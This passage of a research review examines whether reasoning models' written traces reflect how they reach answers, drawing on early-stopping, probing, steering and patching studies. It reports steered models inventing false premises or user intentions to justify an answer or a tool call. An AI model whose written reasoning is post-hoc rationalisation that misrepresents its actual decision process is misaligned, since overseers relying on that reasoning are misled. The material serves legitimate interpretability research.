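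Changes that preserve the trace's content can also lower accuracy. When another model paraphrased the trace up to the point of intervention, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. Most of them also wrote much shorter traces, about 60% shorter in several cases. Accuracy fell because the models left out later reasoning that they would otherwise have written. The loss of doubt may not be the whole cause, since the unfamiliar style may have disrupted the models in other ways.

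Errors in the reasoning reduce accuracy more than unnecessary steps do. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on mathematics problems with five kinds of damage to the reasoning. An arithmetic error reduced accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Extra steps reduced it by no more than 6%, even in the smallest. A model can apparently ignore unnecessary steps and still be misled by an error. This fits the number-changing test, in which the model didn't need the later text to reach its answer, but altering that text could change the answer.

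### Provisional and final answers look alike

Both the boundary and the stages depend on information from the end of the trace. The threshold uses the confidence after the full trace, the boundary is the largest rise anywhere in the trace, and a guess counts as final only if it matches the model's final answer. In the invented example, a reader who stops at sentence 2 sees an answer with 70% confidence and can't tell that the model will drop it.

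Brown and colleagues give a real example in which Qwen3-4B was solving a pie chart problem whose correct answer is 107°. Its forced answer reached 107 after 1,235 tokens, later changed to 106, then returned to 107 and stayed there from token 1,573. Stopping a little after the first 107 would have given the wrong answer.

Lorup measured how much accuracy a model loses when it stops early without knowing how its trace would end. If Qwen3.5-9B had stopped as soon as its answer was fixed, it would have used 44% of its tokens on hard problems and 35% on a broader set. By the definition of "fixed", it would also have kept every answer, but nobody can apply this rule while the model is writing. A rule that can run in real time stops when three consecutive forced answers agree. On the hard problems, it used 45% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, from 73.2% to 64.0%. On the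 broader set, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Stopping after only two matching answers lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on the hard problems and 4.5 points on the broader set.

Text that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful, because an answer that stays the same for several thousand more tokens is less likely to change later. Lorup accepted a trace without drawing a second one if its final answer matched its last two forced answers. This solved 1,979 of 2,310 problems, compared with 1,984 for a method that always drew at least two traces, and it used a third fewer tokens. The experiment shows that an outside program can use this stability as evidence, but not whether the model itself does.

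### Predicting the stage from hidden states

Hidden states might already distinguish a provisional answer from a final one. To find out, Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to predict whether the model had no guess, a mid-guess or a final guess at each sentence. The probes pool hidden states from a short stretch of recent text, so they can run while the model writes. The researchers trained them on MATH-500 and recorded when each first predicted a final guess:

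| Model and test set | Too early | "Detected" | Exactly at the boundary | Median delay, as a share of the trace | Tokens saved (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 6% | 92% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other datasets | 3–20% | 69–97% | 20–23% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma 4, MATH-500 | 16% | 62% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma 4, other datasets | 0% | 98–99% | 0–7% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
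| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 2% | 98% | 4% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B, other datasets | 0–21% | 78–98% | 4–25% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The study defines detection as a prediction within two sentences after the boundary, but its reported detection rates must include predictions made at any time after the boundary. On the datasets other than MATH-500, Gemma's probe has a detection rate of 98–99% but a median delay of at least a quarter of the trace. In the appendix, the detected and early shares for gpt-oss-20b add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no share for late predictions. The appendix also gives Gemma's selected probe a detection rate of 95% on MATH-500, against 62% in the main results. The table supports the claim that the probes usually avoid stopping too early, but not that they locate the boundary.

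The probes may also depend on clues that are visible in the text. Belkhiter and colleagues trained a classifier to label reasoning steps from their text alone and found that, after the first correct answer, models restate the problem less often and write more verification and concluding statements. Stopping at this shift saved 20–50% of tokens on standard benchmarks at comparable accuracy. A probe could do well by detecting the same shift, and Scalena and colleagues didn't compare theirs with a text classifier.

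When the gpt-oss-20b probe is used as an early-exit rule, stopping sooner saves more tokens but loses more accuracy. On MATH-500, stopping at the first prediction of a final guess saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full trace's accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe consistently beat cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, so it responds to differences between traces.

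The results were favourable except on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and the probe saved only 6% of tokens. Models often hold confident but wrong intermediate answers on these puzzles, and a probe trained on mathematics may have mistaken some of them for final ones. The 6% is an average, and a few traces may have lost most of their text, so the result doesn't show that the last 6% of every trace was essential. The abstract describes the accuracy loss as negligible, but that isn't true on ZebraLogic.

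### Training a model to stop sooner

Labels made with hindsight can still teach a model when to stop. Brown and colleagues used completed traces to mark the points from which the forced answer no longer changed, and trained Qwen3-4B to end its reasoning at such points. On MATH-500, the trained model used 40% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.7%. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens saved slightly fewer tokens and reduced accuracy to 87.7%. The trained model therefore learned something about which answers would last, although it could solve most of these problems comfortably.

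A model trained to reason more briefly can solve fewer hard problems than the original model when the original has enough tokens to finish. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct solutions, without marking any stopping points. The resulting Concise-9B used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, with almost the same accuracy when both models were limited to 32,000 thinking tokens. On the traces where Lorup had forced answers, 86% of the reduction in reasoning came from the part after the answer was settled. When Lorup let unfinished traces run to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model. Fifteen of those were competition mathematics problems, on which the original model often reached a correct answer only after the first 32,000 tokens.

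## Altering the hidden states

Cutting off or corrupting a trace changes the text that the model reads. A probe can read an answer from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information, so researchers have to change the hidden state itself to test whether the information affects the final answer.

Suppose a model must say whether a sentence about someone using an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The mismatch in dates probably affects the hidden states as the model reads the sentence, and a probe could use this effect to predict the answer "yes". But the model might instead reach its answer by writing out the two dates and comparing them. The probe would be equally accurate whether or not the model used the information the probe detected.

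Steering and patching are two common ways to test whether hidden states affect the answer. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, usually one that points from the states typical of one answer towards those typical of another. Patching replaces a hidden state with one saved from a different run. Any large change can disrupt a model and alter its answer, so both methods need a comparison with equally large random changes.

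Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a signal that predicted a model's behaviour but gave them little control over it. They put an error into one step of Gemma-2-9B's solutions, removed everything after that step and let the model continue. A linear probe predicted whether the model would follow the error to a wrong answer, with an AUC of up to 0.78. But adding a vector along a probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than adding random vectors did. A combination of eight directions at the strongest setting did better, changing the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error. The weak result may only reflect a crude intervention, as may the result Nwadike and colleagues got when they pushed activations towards "correct".

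### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether an answer that a probe can decode before a model starts reasoning also influences the model's final answer. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms, check statements about the order of objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and say whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

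The probe reads the hidden state at that last colon. Cox and colleagues averaged these states over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and w. These are the AUCs at the best layer:

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
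| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social judgement | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUC of roughly 0.88. An AUC of 0.999 means that the probe also predicts the model's mistakes.

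Cox and colleagues attribute the lower AUCs on logical deduction to the model working out these answers while it reasons. This explanation fits the differences between the four tasks, because reasoning improves accuracy most on logical deduction, but it doesn't fit the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points of accuracy from reasoning on this task and has the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and has the lowest. The 2B model's sampled answers may be less consistent and so harder to predict.

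An answer that a probe can decode early may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism questions, where the answers had been almost perfectly predictable beforehand, the models changed 52–78% of them. The researchers accept this and claim only that the model forms an answer early, not that the answer is final.

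To steer a model, they added a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token t after the prompt:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw.

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, with strengths of up to 20. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors at right angles to w and of the same length.

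Steering along w changed more answers than steering along random vectors for every model and task. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors disturbed these larger models less. The flip rate for random vectors generally levelled off around 50%, as expected from a model guessing on yes-or-no questions. At high strengths, the models often gave no readable answer, and the researchers ended most of the tests before reaching the maximum strength.

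Random vectors are a fairly weak comparison, because a random direction among more than a thousand dimensions probably has little to do with anything the model represents. Comparing w with a vector taken from an unrelated yes-or-no decision would better test whether w affects this answer in particular.

### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues then looked at the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. They used GPT-5-mini to check whether each text contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from the rest of the text.

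In some cases the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, which the researchers call confabulation. When one model was steered towards "yes" on whether Lionel Messi could plausibly have shot a free throw, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which they call non-entailment. Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

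The most common outcome, however, combined both faults. The researchers had the judge classify a random sample of 200 flipped cases a second time to check its consistency. Its first classifications were:

| Reasoning in the flipped case | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| False premise, conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, conclusion doesn't follow | 40 |
| False premise, conclusion doesn't follow | 108 |
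| Judged sound, although the answer was wrong | 5 |

The second round gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

The 108 cases are relevant to the objection that steering merely breaks the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that random vectors flip fewer answers, and that inventing a premise to support the new answer requires intact reasoning. Their reply is convincing for the Messi example, but it doesn't cover texts with false premises and a conclusion that still doesn't follow from them. Such texts also become more common as the steering gets stronger, which one would expect if the reasoning were breaking down.

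Steering may instead change the facts the model writes down, with the answer then following from the text. In that case, the vector would represent something about the content of the reasoning rather than the answer. Cox and colleagues point to cases like the limes, where the answer changes but the text stays correct, so the text can't have caused the change. But only 40 of the 200 cases are like this. In the 47 cases like Messi's, the answer follows from the altered text, so they fit both explanations equally well.

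### The vector also acts on the answer

The limes example has a simpler explanation. Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, so the vector may have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that moment without affecting anything earlier. They acknowledge this and say that separating the two effects would require switching the vector off before the answer begins, which they leave to future work.

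They nevertheless argue that the vector represents concepts from which the answer follows, and does not merely favour an answer token. They computed it only from hidden states that precede the reasoning, and steering with it can lead the model to invent premises that fit the answer. When they passed the vector through the model's output stage, the highest-scoring words included general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They leave open whether steering changes an early commitment to an answer.

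Another reason to leave this open is that the steering starts after the prompt, so it never changes the hidden state at the colon, where the probe found the answer. The experiment shows that pushing later states towards "implausible" can make a model answer "implausible". The steering would probably have this effect even if the model had formed no answer beforehand, or had formed one and never used it.

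*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) shows that the intervention can be restricted to the reasoning. Its main experiments steered models towards emotions such as fear and sadness while they made choices. An additional test applied the steering only during the reasoning. In several tasks, the choices shifted in much the same way as when the steering also covered the final answer, which suggests that much of the effect came through the reasoning. Cox and colleagues' vectors could behave differently, though, because they target an answer rather than an emotion.

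### Mixed results on reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms. On the other tasks, it was considerably lower than for the instruction-tuned models. Steering changed few answers on any task, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer. Its effect was almost the same as that of random vectors.

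They suggest that reasoning models rely more on their traces because training rewards traces that lead to correct answers. They also argue that a confident reasoning model would still have good reason to settle on an answer early, since working everything out again uses tokens. The experiment can't show which idea is right, because the steering method may have failed for technical reasons. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of their own steering tests in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought this design required a different technique.

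Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a weather service, or to respond without one. Before the trace began, linear probes predicted this decision with AUCs above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The researchers computed a difference of means from these early states and added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. At the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each figure, it changed the decision this often:

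| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

They also tested a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, a stricter comparison that Cox and colleagues lacked. This vector changed none of the decisions, so the direction matters, at least for tool calls.

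The traces often justified the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it couldn't play music. When steered, it noted the same limitation and then set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the responses had changed. They agreed on the category for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 53 of those responses used invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

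Steering worked better when the model reasoned. On When2Call, turning off Qwen3-4B's reasoning reduced the share of induced calls from 62% to 29% and of suppressed calls from 49% to 18%. The vector probably works partly by changing the reasoning trace, since turning off reasoning should have made little difference if the vector acted mainly on the tokens of the tool call. However, a trace also gives the vector many more tokens to act on.

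These results show that researchers can steer at least some decisions of reasoning models. They don't show that the decision before the trace causes the final one, because here too the researchers keep applying the vector until the end. Whether a model calls a tool also depends heavily on whether the prompt offers a suitable one. The early signal may represent the tool's availability, which the model can check again at any point in the trace.

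### Swapping states within a solution

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon tried two interventions on Qwen3.5-4B's solutions to synthetic logic puzzles. Their probes had already found a strong signal for the candidate the model would mention next and hardly any for its final answer. In the first intervention, a form of steering, they calculated which small change to a layer-20 hidden state would most increase a probe's score for a chosen candidate, then pushed the state in that direction by 40% of the state's length.

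Before interpreting the results, the researchers checked whether steering could change an answer at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, though it did alter the next token before 20 of 400 mentions of wrong candidates. Since steering couldn't change the answer even as the model wrote it, it can't show that earlier states have no influence on the answer, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

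They then tried patching. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its layer-20 state with the state from just before it named a different candidate in the same solution. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of 397 cases. A state from a random position had this effect in only 8.6% of cases, and random noise of the same size in 0.3%. When the replacement came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98.2% of the time. The effect therefore depended on which candidate the model was about to name at the point the replacement state came from.

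The final answer changed in 0.5% of the 397 cases after the swap (about two cases), compared with 0.3% without any intervention (about one). Han and colleagues decline to conclude that the swapped states have no influence on the final answer, because they added the experiment after the steering had failed and hadn't specified in advance how small an effect would count as none.

The swapped states encode the next name, so their effect on the next mention was expected and is also less informative than it looks. The final answer depends on the puzzle and the rest of the solution too, which the model can still read through attention, and one wrong name partway through may not affect the unfinished calculation. Swapping even a state that normally contributes to the answer could therefore leave the answer unchanged.

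### Moving a state into a run without reasoning

Patching can also test whether a state from a written solution helps a model that has to answer immediately. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. They saved the hidden states from a step-by-step solution, then ran the same question again with an instruction to give only the answer. In the second run, they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with a saved state from the same layer and let the model continue.

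Without patching, the models answered 8.7% and 19.8% of the questions correctly when they had to respond directly. With patching, at least one saved state led to the correct answer on 99.5% and 99.7% of questions, including nearly all those where the step-by-step solution had gone wrong.

A question counts as solved in these percentages if any one of its patches works, and a solution of about 180 tokens, with every other layer tested, allows nearly 3,000 attempts. To test whether the content of the states mattered, the researchers took 100 questions with about 65,000 successful patches and replaced the states with random vectors of the same length. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of these attempts. The content clearly matters, but random vectors still succeeded about 135 times per question on average. They might therefore also solve a large share of the questions at least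 once, but Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report how many.

A random vector can help, possibly because it disrupts the instruction to answer immediately and the model then starts to reason. The saved states seem to work partly this way too. When a patch led Llama to write out a full solution, it was correct 62.5% of the time. When Llama gave only an answer, it was correct 10.8% of the time, barely more often than without patching. States from the first quarter of the solution also succeeded more often than those from the last quarter, which is closer to the answer. Most successful patches therefore probably restart the reasoning rather than deliver a finished answer.

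Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks, using three late layers of the same two models. On average, 17% of the saved states led Llama to the correct answer and 28% led Qwen to it. The paper calls these "recovering" states, but the term can mislead because patching in a typical saved state made the models less accurate. Without patching, Llama answered 46% of the questions correctly and Qwen answered 52%.

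They then averaged the successful states for each question, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and turned the prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. These are the accuracies averaged over the 25 tasks:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step solution | 69% | 77% |
| Turned in the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
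| Turned towards the question's unsuccessful states | 9% | 16% |
| Turned in the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

When given a separate direction for each question, the model outperformed the step-by-step solutions and wrote only about 19 tokens. But the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which states were successful. On a yes-or-no question, they may just have collected states that push towards "yes" whenever "yes" is correct. They could test this by building a direction the same way from states that produce one particular wrong answer. If that direction worked equally well, the method would show that these models are easy to push towards an answer, but provide little evidence of what they had already worked out. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, accuracy didn't improve.

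Both patching studies show what a hidden state can do when patched into a new run, but not what it did in the original solution, where the model could also use the written text and all the other hidden states. Neither study included a reasoning model.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A test of whether an early answer causes the final one should change the hidden states before the trace and then leave the model alone. It could use a reasoning model and pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ in one detail and have different answers. With û as the direction that separates the two answers, scaled to length 1, and x′ as the state from the other question, the altered state would be

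x + [(x′ − x) · û]û.

One way to alter a hidden state is to replace only the part that lies along the answer direction, keeping the change within the range the model normally produces. With four answer options, researchers could also check whether the answer moves to the intended one, which would rarely happen consistently by chance.

They could then combine the original and altered states with different traces, cutting off each trace before it states the answer and forcing one:

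| States before the trace | Trace | What a switch to the intended answer would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered | Written freely by the model | The early state affects the answer by some route |
| Altered | Original text, kept word for word | The effect can reach the answer without a change in the text |
| Original | Text written after the alteration | The changed text is enough to change the answer |
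| Original | Original text | Baseline; there should be no switch |

The second and third rows separate the routes that Cox and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish. The experimenter would also need to check the traces for early statements of the answer, because the model could copy one in the third row.

If altering the hidden states early doesn't change the answer, that result would be informative only if the same method could change the answer at the point where the model writes it. Han and colleagues' steering failed this check. Researchers would also need to decide beforehand how small an effect would still matter, and compare the results with those of equally large changes along the direction of an unrelated decision. A model may also respond to a direction that it doesn't normally rely on, so they should remove the early answer signal without adding another and see whether the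 model still reaches its usual answer.

Finally, researchers could force an answer after the alteration but before the model writes any trace. If the forced answer differs from the original, but the model returns to its original answer after a full trace, the trace has corrected for the alteration. On questions the model could already answer without reasoning, that would be direct evidence that text written after an answer is available can still protect that answer from error.

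## What happens around words such as "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "let me double-check" and then go back over something they have already worked out. The answer may still be undecided at that point, or the model may have learned in training to write these words even after the answer has settled. A probe can help distinguish these cases because it estimates how settled the answer is as the model writes.

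### Doubt in confident and less confident traces

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark three kinds of event in the traces: reconsiderations ("let me reconsider"), realizations ("I just realized") and backtracking, in which the model corrects an earlier step. They call all of these inflection points. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% from the start and never fell below that. These are the rates per step in those traces and in the rest:

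| Inflection points per step | Probe stays above 90% | Other traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| R1, realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| R1, backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| R1, total | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, total | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 reconsiders a little over twice as often per step when the probe is less confident. The paper's abstract overstates this pattern in claiming that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflection points per step, which fits the two group rates only if the confident traces held about 28% of all steps. At 0.020 inflection points per step, those traces held about 15% of all inflection points (0.28 × 0.020 / 0.038). The same calculation gives 10% for GPT-OSS.

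The other traces don't all contain large shifts, either. A trace in which the probe's confidence stays at 85% throughout still falls into the less confident group. The comparison therefore shows that doubt is more common where the probe's confidence is lower, which would also happen if hard questions produced both more doubt and lower confidence. It can't show that a particular "wait" was prompted by uncertainty at that moment.

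The labels may also favour the conclusion that reconsideration is genuine. Gemini was instructed to be conservative and flag only "genuine course changes". If R1 wrote "let me double-check", repeated its calculation and got the same result, Gemini could reasonably have left the passage unmarked, yet these routine rechecks are the ones a reader would suspect of being for show.

### Which comes first

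Boppana and colleagues tested whether individual expressions of doubt accompany individual changes in the model's internal answer. They defined a probe shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability from one step to the next, then compared the ten steps after a shift with stretches that contained no shift.

The results are inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, while shifts were hardly more common after an inflection point. This suggests that the hidden states change before the text does. The pattern disappeared for R1 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the researchers report that inflection points tended to come before shifts on both datasets. But according to their appendix, GPT-OSS on MMLU also reconsidered more often after a shift (59% of the time, against 35% without one), so the association seems to run both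 ways on that dataset. The results also depend substantially on the window and the size of shift required, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple local relationship.

Even the clearest result could come from differences between traces. A trace in which the probe stays above 90% can't contain a 20-point shift, so these confident traces contribute only stretches without shifts. Since they also contain fewer doubts, doubts would look more common after shifts even if their timing within a trace were random. Comparing stretches of the same trace would remove this problem.

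Single traces can show clearly that reconsidering changed the answer. The statement in the Python question, `print tuple[0]`, works in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3. When R1's reasoning reached this difference, the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option together. It is harder to tell whether the hidden states changed before the text did, because the probe also reads the states that R1 computes while writing the correction.

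### What follows the first written answer

When a model writes down candidate answers as it reasons, researchers can track them without probes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model picked out the lines that stated a candidate answer, and a program checked whether each candidate was correct. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they checked.

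Over 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next repeated the same answer or, at least, another correct one. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate and the final answer:

| Model | First → final, average of five sets | First → final, MATH-500 | Share of tokens after the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
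| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 → 81.2% | 93.1 → 96.2% | 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 → 64.4% | 85.2 → 90.8% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 → 65.1% | 84.4 → 89.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 → 84.7% | 92.2 → 97.4% | 29% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 → 81.4% | 92.3 → 94.9% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 → 82.4% | 90.9 → 93.9% | 21% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0 → 85.0% | 94.0 → 97.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 89.1 → 90.6% | 95.2 → 98.4% | 30% |

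Kang and colleagues correctly conclude that later text mostly confirms the first answer. But the 2% figure makes corrections look rarer than they are, because it counts steps between candidate answers instead of traces. Qwen3-8B states about 5.4 candidate answers per trace, so each trace has about 4.4 steps. A net gain of 3.5 correct answers per 100 traces is therefore only 0.8% of the steps, although it removes almost a fifth of the errors.

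On MATH-500, the final answers of Qwen3-8B and R1 contain two thirds fewer errors than their first answers, though most first answers are already right. Some of the apparent corrections may be extraction errors. If the language model extracted an intermediate result as the first answer, the real answer would later look like a correction. A 6% extraction error rate is large compared with the 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers that were wrong.

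Later text can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On the AMC competition problems, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 92.8% to 90.7%, a net loss of about seven correct answers across 332 traces.

An early-stopping experiment provides a partial check on these figures. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers, stopped Qwen3-8B at the first one and let it write its final response. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points gained after the first candidate, but the match is partly coincidental. On AIME 2024, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although the first candidates were only 0.4 points less accurate than the final answers, so the detector probably sometimes stopped the model before there was a proper answer. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 3.0 points,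 compared with an apparent gain of 5.2 after the first candidate. Both measures indicate that the later text prevents errors, but neither is precise enough to establish exactly how many.

The models also recheck most on easier problems, where rechecking is least necessary. Magistral-Small wrote 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and about four on the much harder AIME problems.

### Training on traces with more rechecking

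Models learn a lot from traces full of rechecking, which is surprising if rechecking mostly confirms an earlier answer. Kang and colleagues took traces that stated the correct answer more than six times and made six versions, cut after the first through the sixth candidate answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version, using 28 million tokens each time.

For Qwen3-8B traces, training on those cut at the sixth candidate answer gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on those cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later corrections for 0.3. For R1 traces, the gain was 3.8 points, including 1.15 from corrections. The researchers suggest that rechecks show a model several ways to solve a problem, which helps it get the first answer right. However, traces whose first candidate is correct contain hardly any corrections,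 so they give a model little chance to learn how to make them.

The researchers tested this directly in a further experiment on 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%. Accuracy hardly changed, and the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed around 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen. Imitating corrections evidently didn't teach these small models to correct themselves.

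Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, had a similar effect in two other models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of later text rose by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### Hidden states just before "wait"

A model might write "wait" because of something in its hidden states that also affects what it does next. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features of this kind in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the hidden states of two related models into a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their crosscoder had 32,768 features and compared the model with its base version at layer 15.

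For each feature j, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if the feature were switched off just before the word:

contribution ≈ fⱼ (vⱼ · ∇M),

where fⱼ is the feature's activation, vⱼ its direction in the hidden state and ∇M the gradient of the probability of "wait". This is a linear approximation that avoids running the model again for every feature. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

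The features that promote "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "but". Those that suppress it were more varied, and some were active when the model was finishing its reasoning or starting again from an earlier step. On a question about prime numbers, steering along some of these features made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or move towards a conclusion. Steering along many of the promoting features just made it repeat "wait".

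The features therefore affect more than one word, but they provide little evidence about whether the doubt is useful. Troitskii and colleagues steered along four of them for the first 100 tokens on 100 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 81% without steering, 79% to 84% with the three features that suppress "wait", and 61% with the one that promotes it. All four made the text longer. The study had no comparison with random vectors, so the fall to 61% could just be disruption from steering. It also didn't measure how confident the model was in its answer before each "wait", so it can't show whether the word follows real uncertainty.

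### Checks that the model ignores

Some rechecks have almost no effect on the answer, and Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In some cases, the model based its answer on damaged reasoning steps, even though a correct recheck came after them.

They tested whether steering could make a model use the correct result of a recheck it had ignored. They subtracted the average hidden state of decorative steps from that of influential steps, then added the difference to the hidden state at every token of the recheck. At the best layer, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of cases.

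The direction seems to work by drawing attention to the step. Steering raised attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 32%. In a related test on MATH, the researchers added the direction to an altered step that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had been ignoring. The model then followed the error to a wrong answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% when they added a random vector. The 51% figure for rechecks has no random-vector comparison, and it comes from the layer that worked best.

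The ignored rechecks are evidence that not every recheck would catch an error. But the model had to answer immediately in these tests. If it had been allowed to continue, it might have noticed that its recheck disagreed with its earlier working.

### Resampling from a sentence

"Wait" contains no calculation, so one would hardly expect it to change an answer forced immediately afterwards. Its effect, if any, should come through what the model writes next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this by letting R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continue 100 times from each sentence of a trace. They compared the final answers with those from continuations in which a sentence of different meaning had taken its place:

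importance of S = D[p(answer | another sentence), p(answer | S)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The two methods give different results for which sentences matter most. Forced answers changed most after sentences that performed a calculation. In the resampling test, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked. Calculations mattered less, presumably because the model would have done them anyway once it had chosen its plan.

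In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 12 it writes that it will recheck, and at sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. After reaching 19, the model writes that this conflicts with 20, checks its arithmetic again and explains the mistake.

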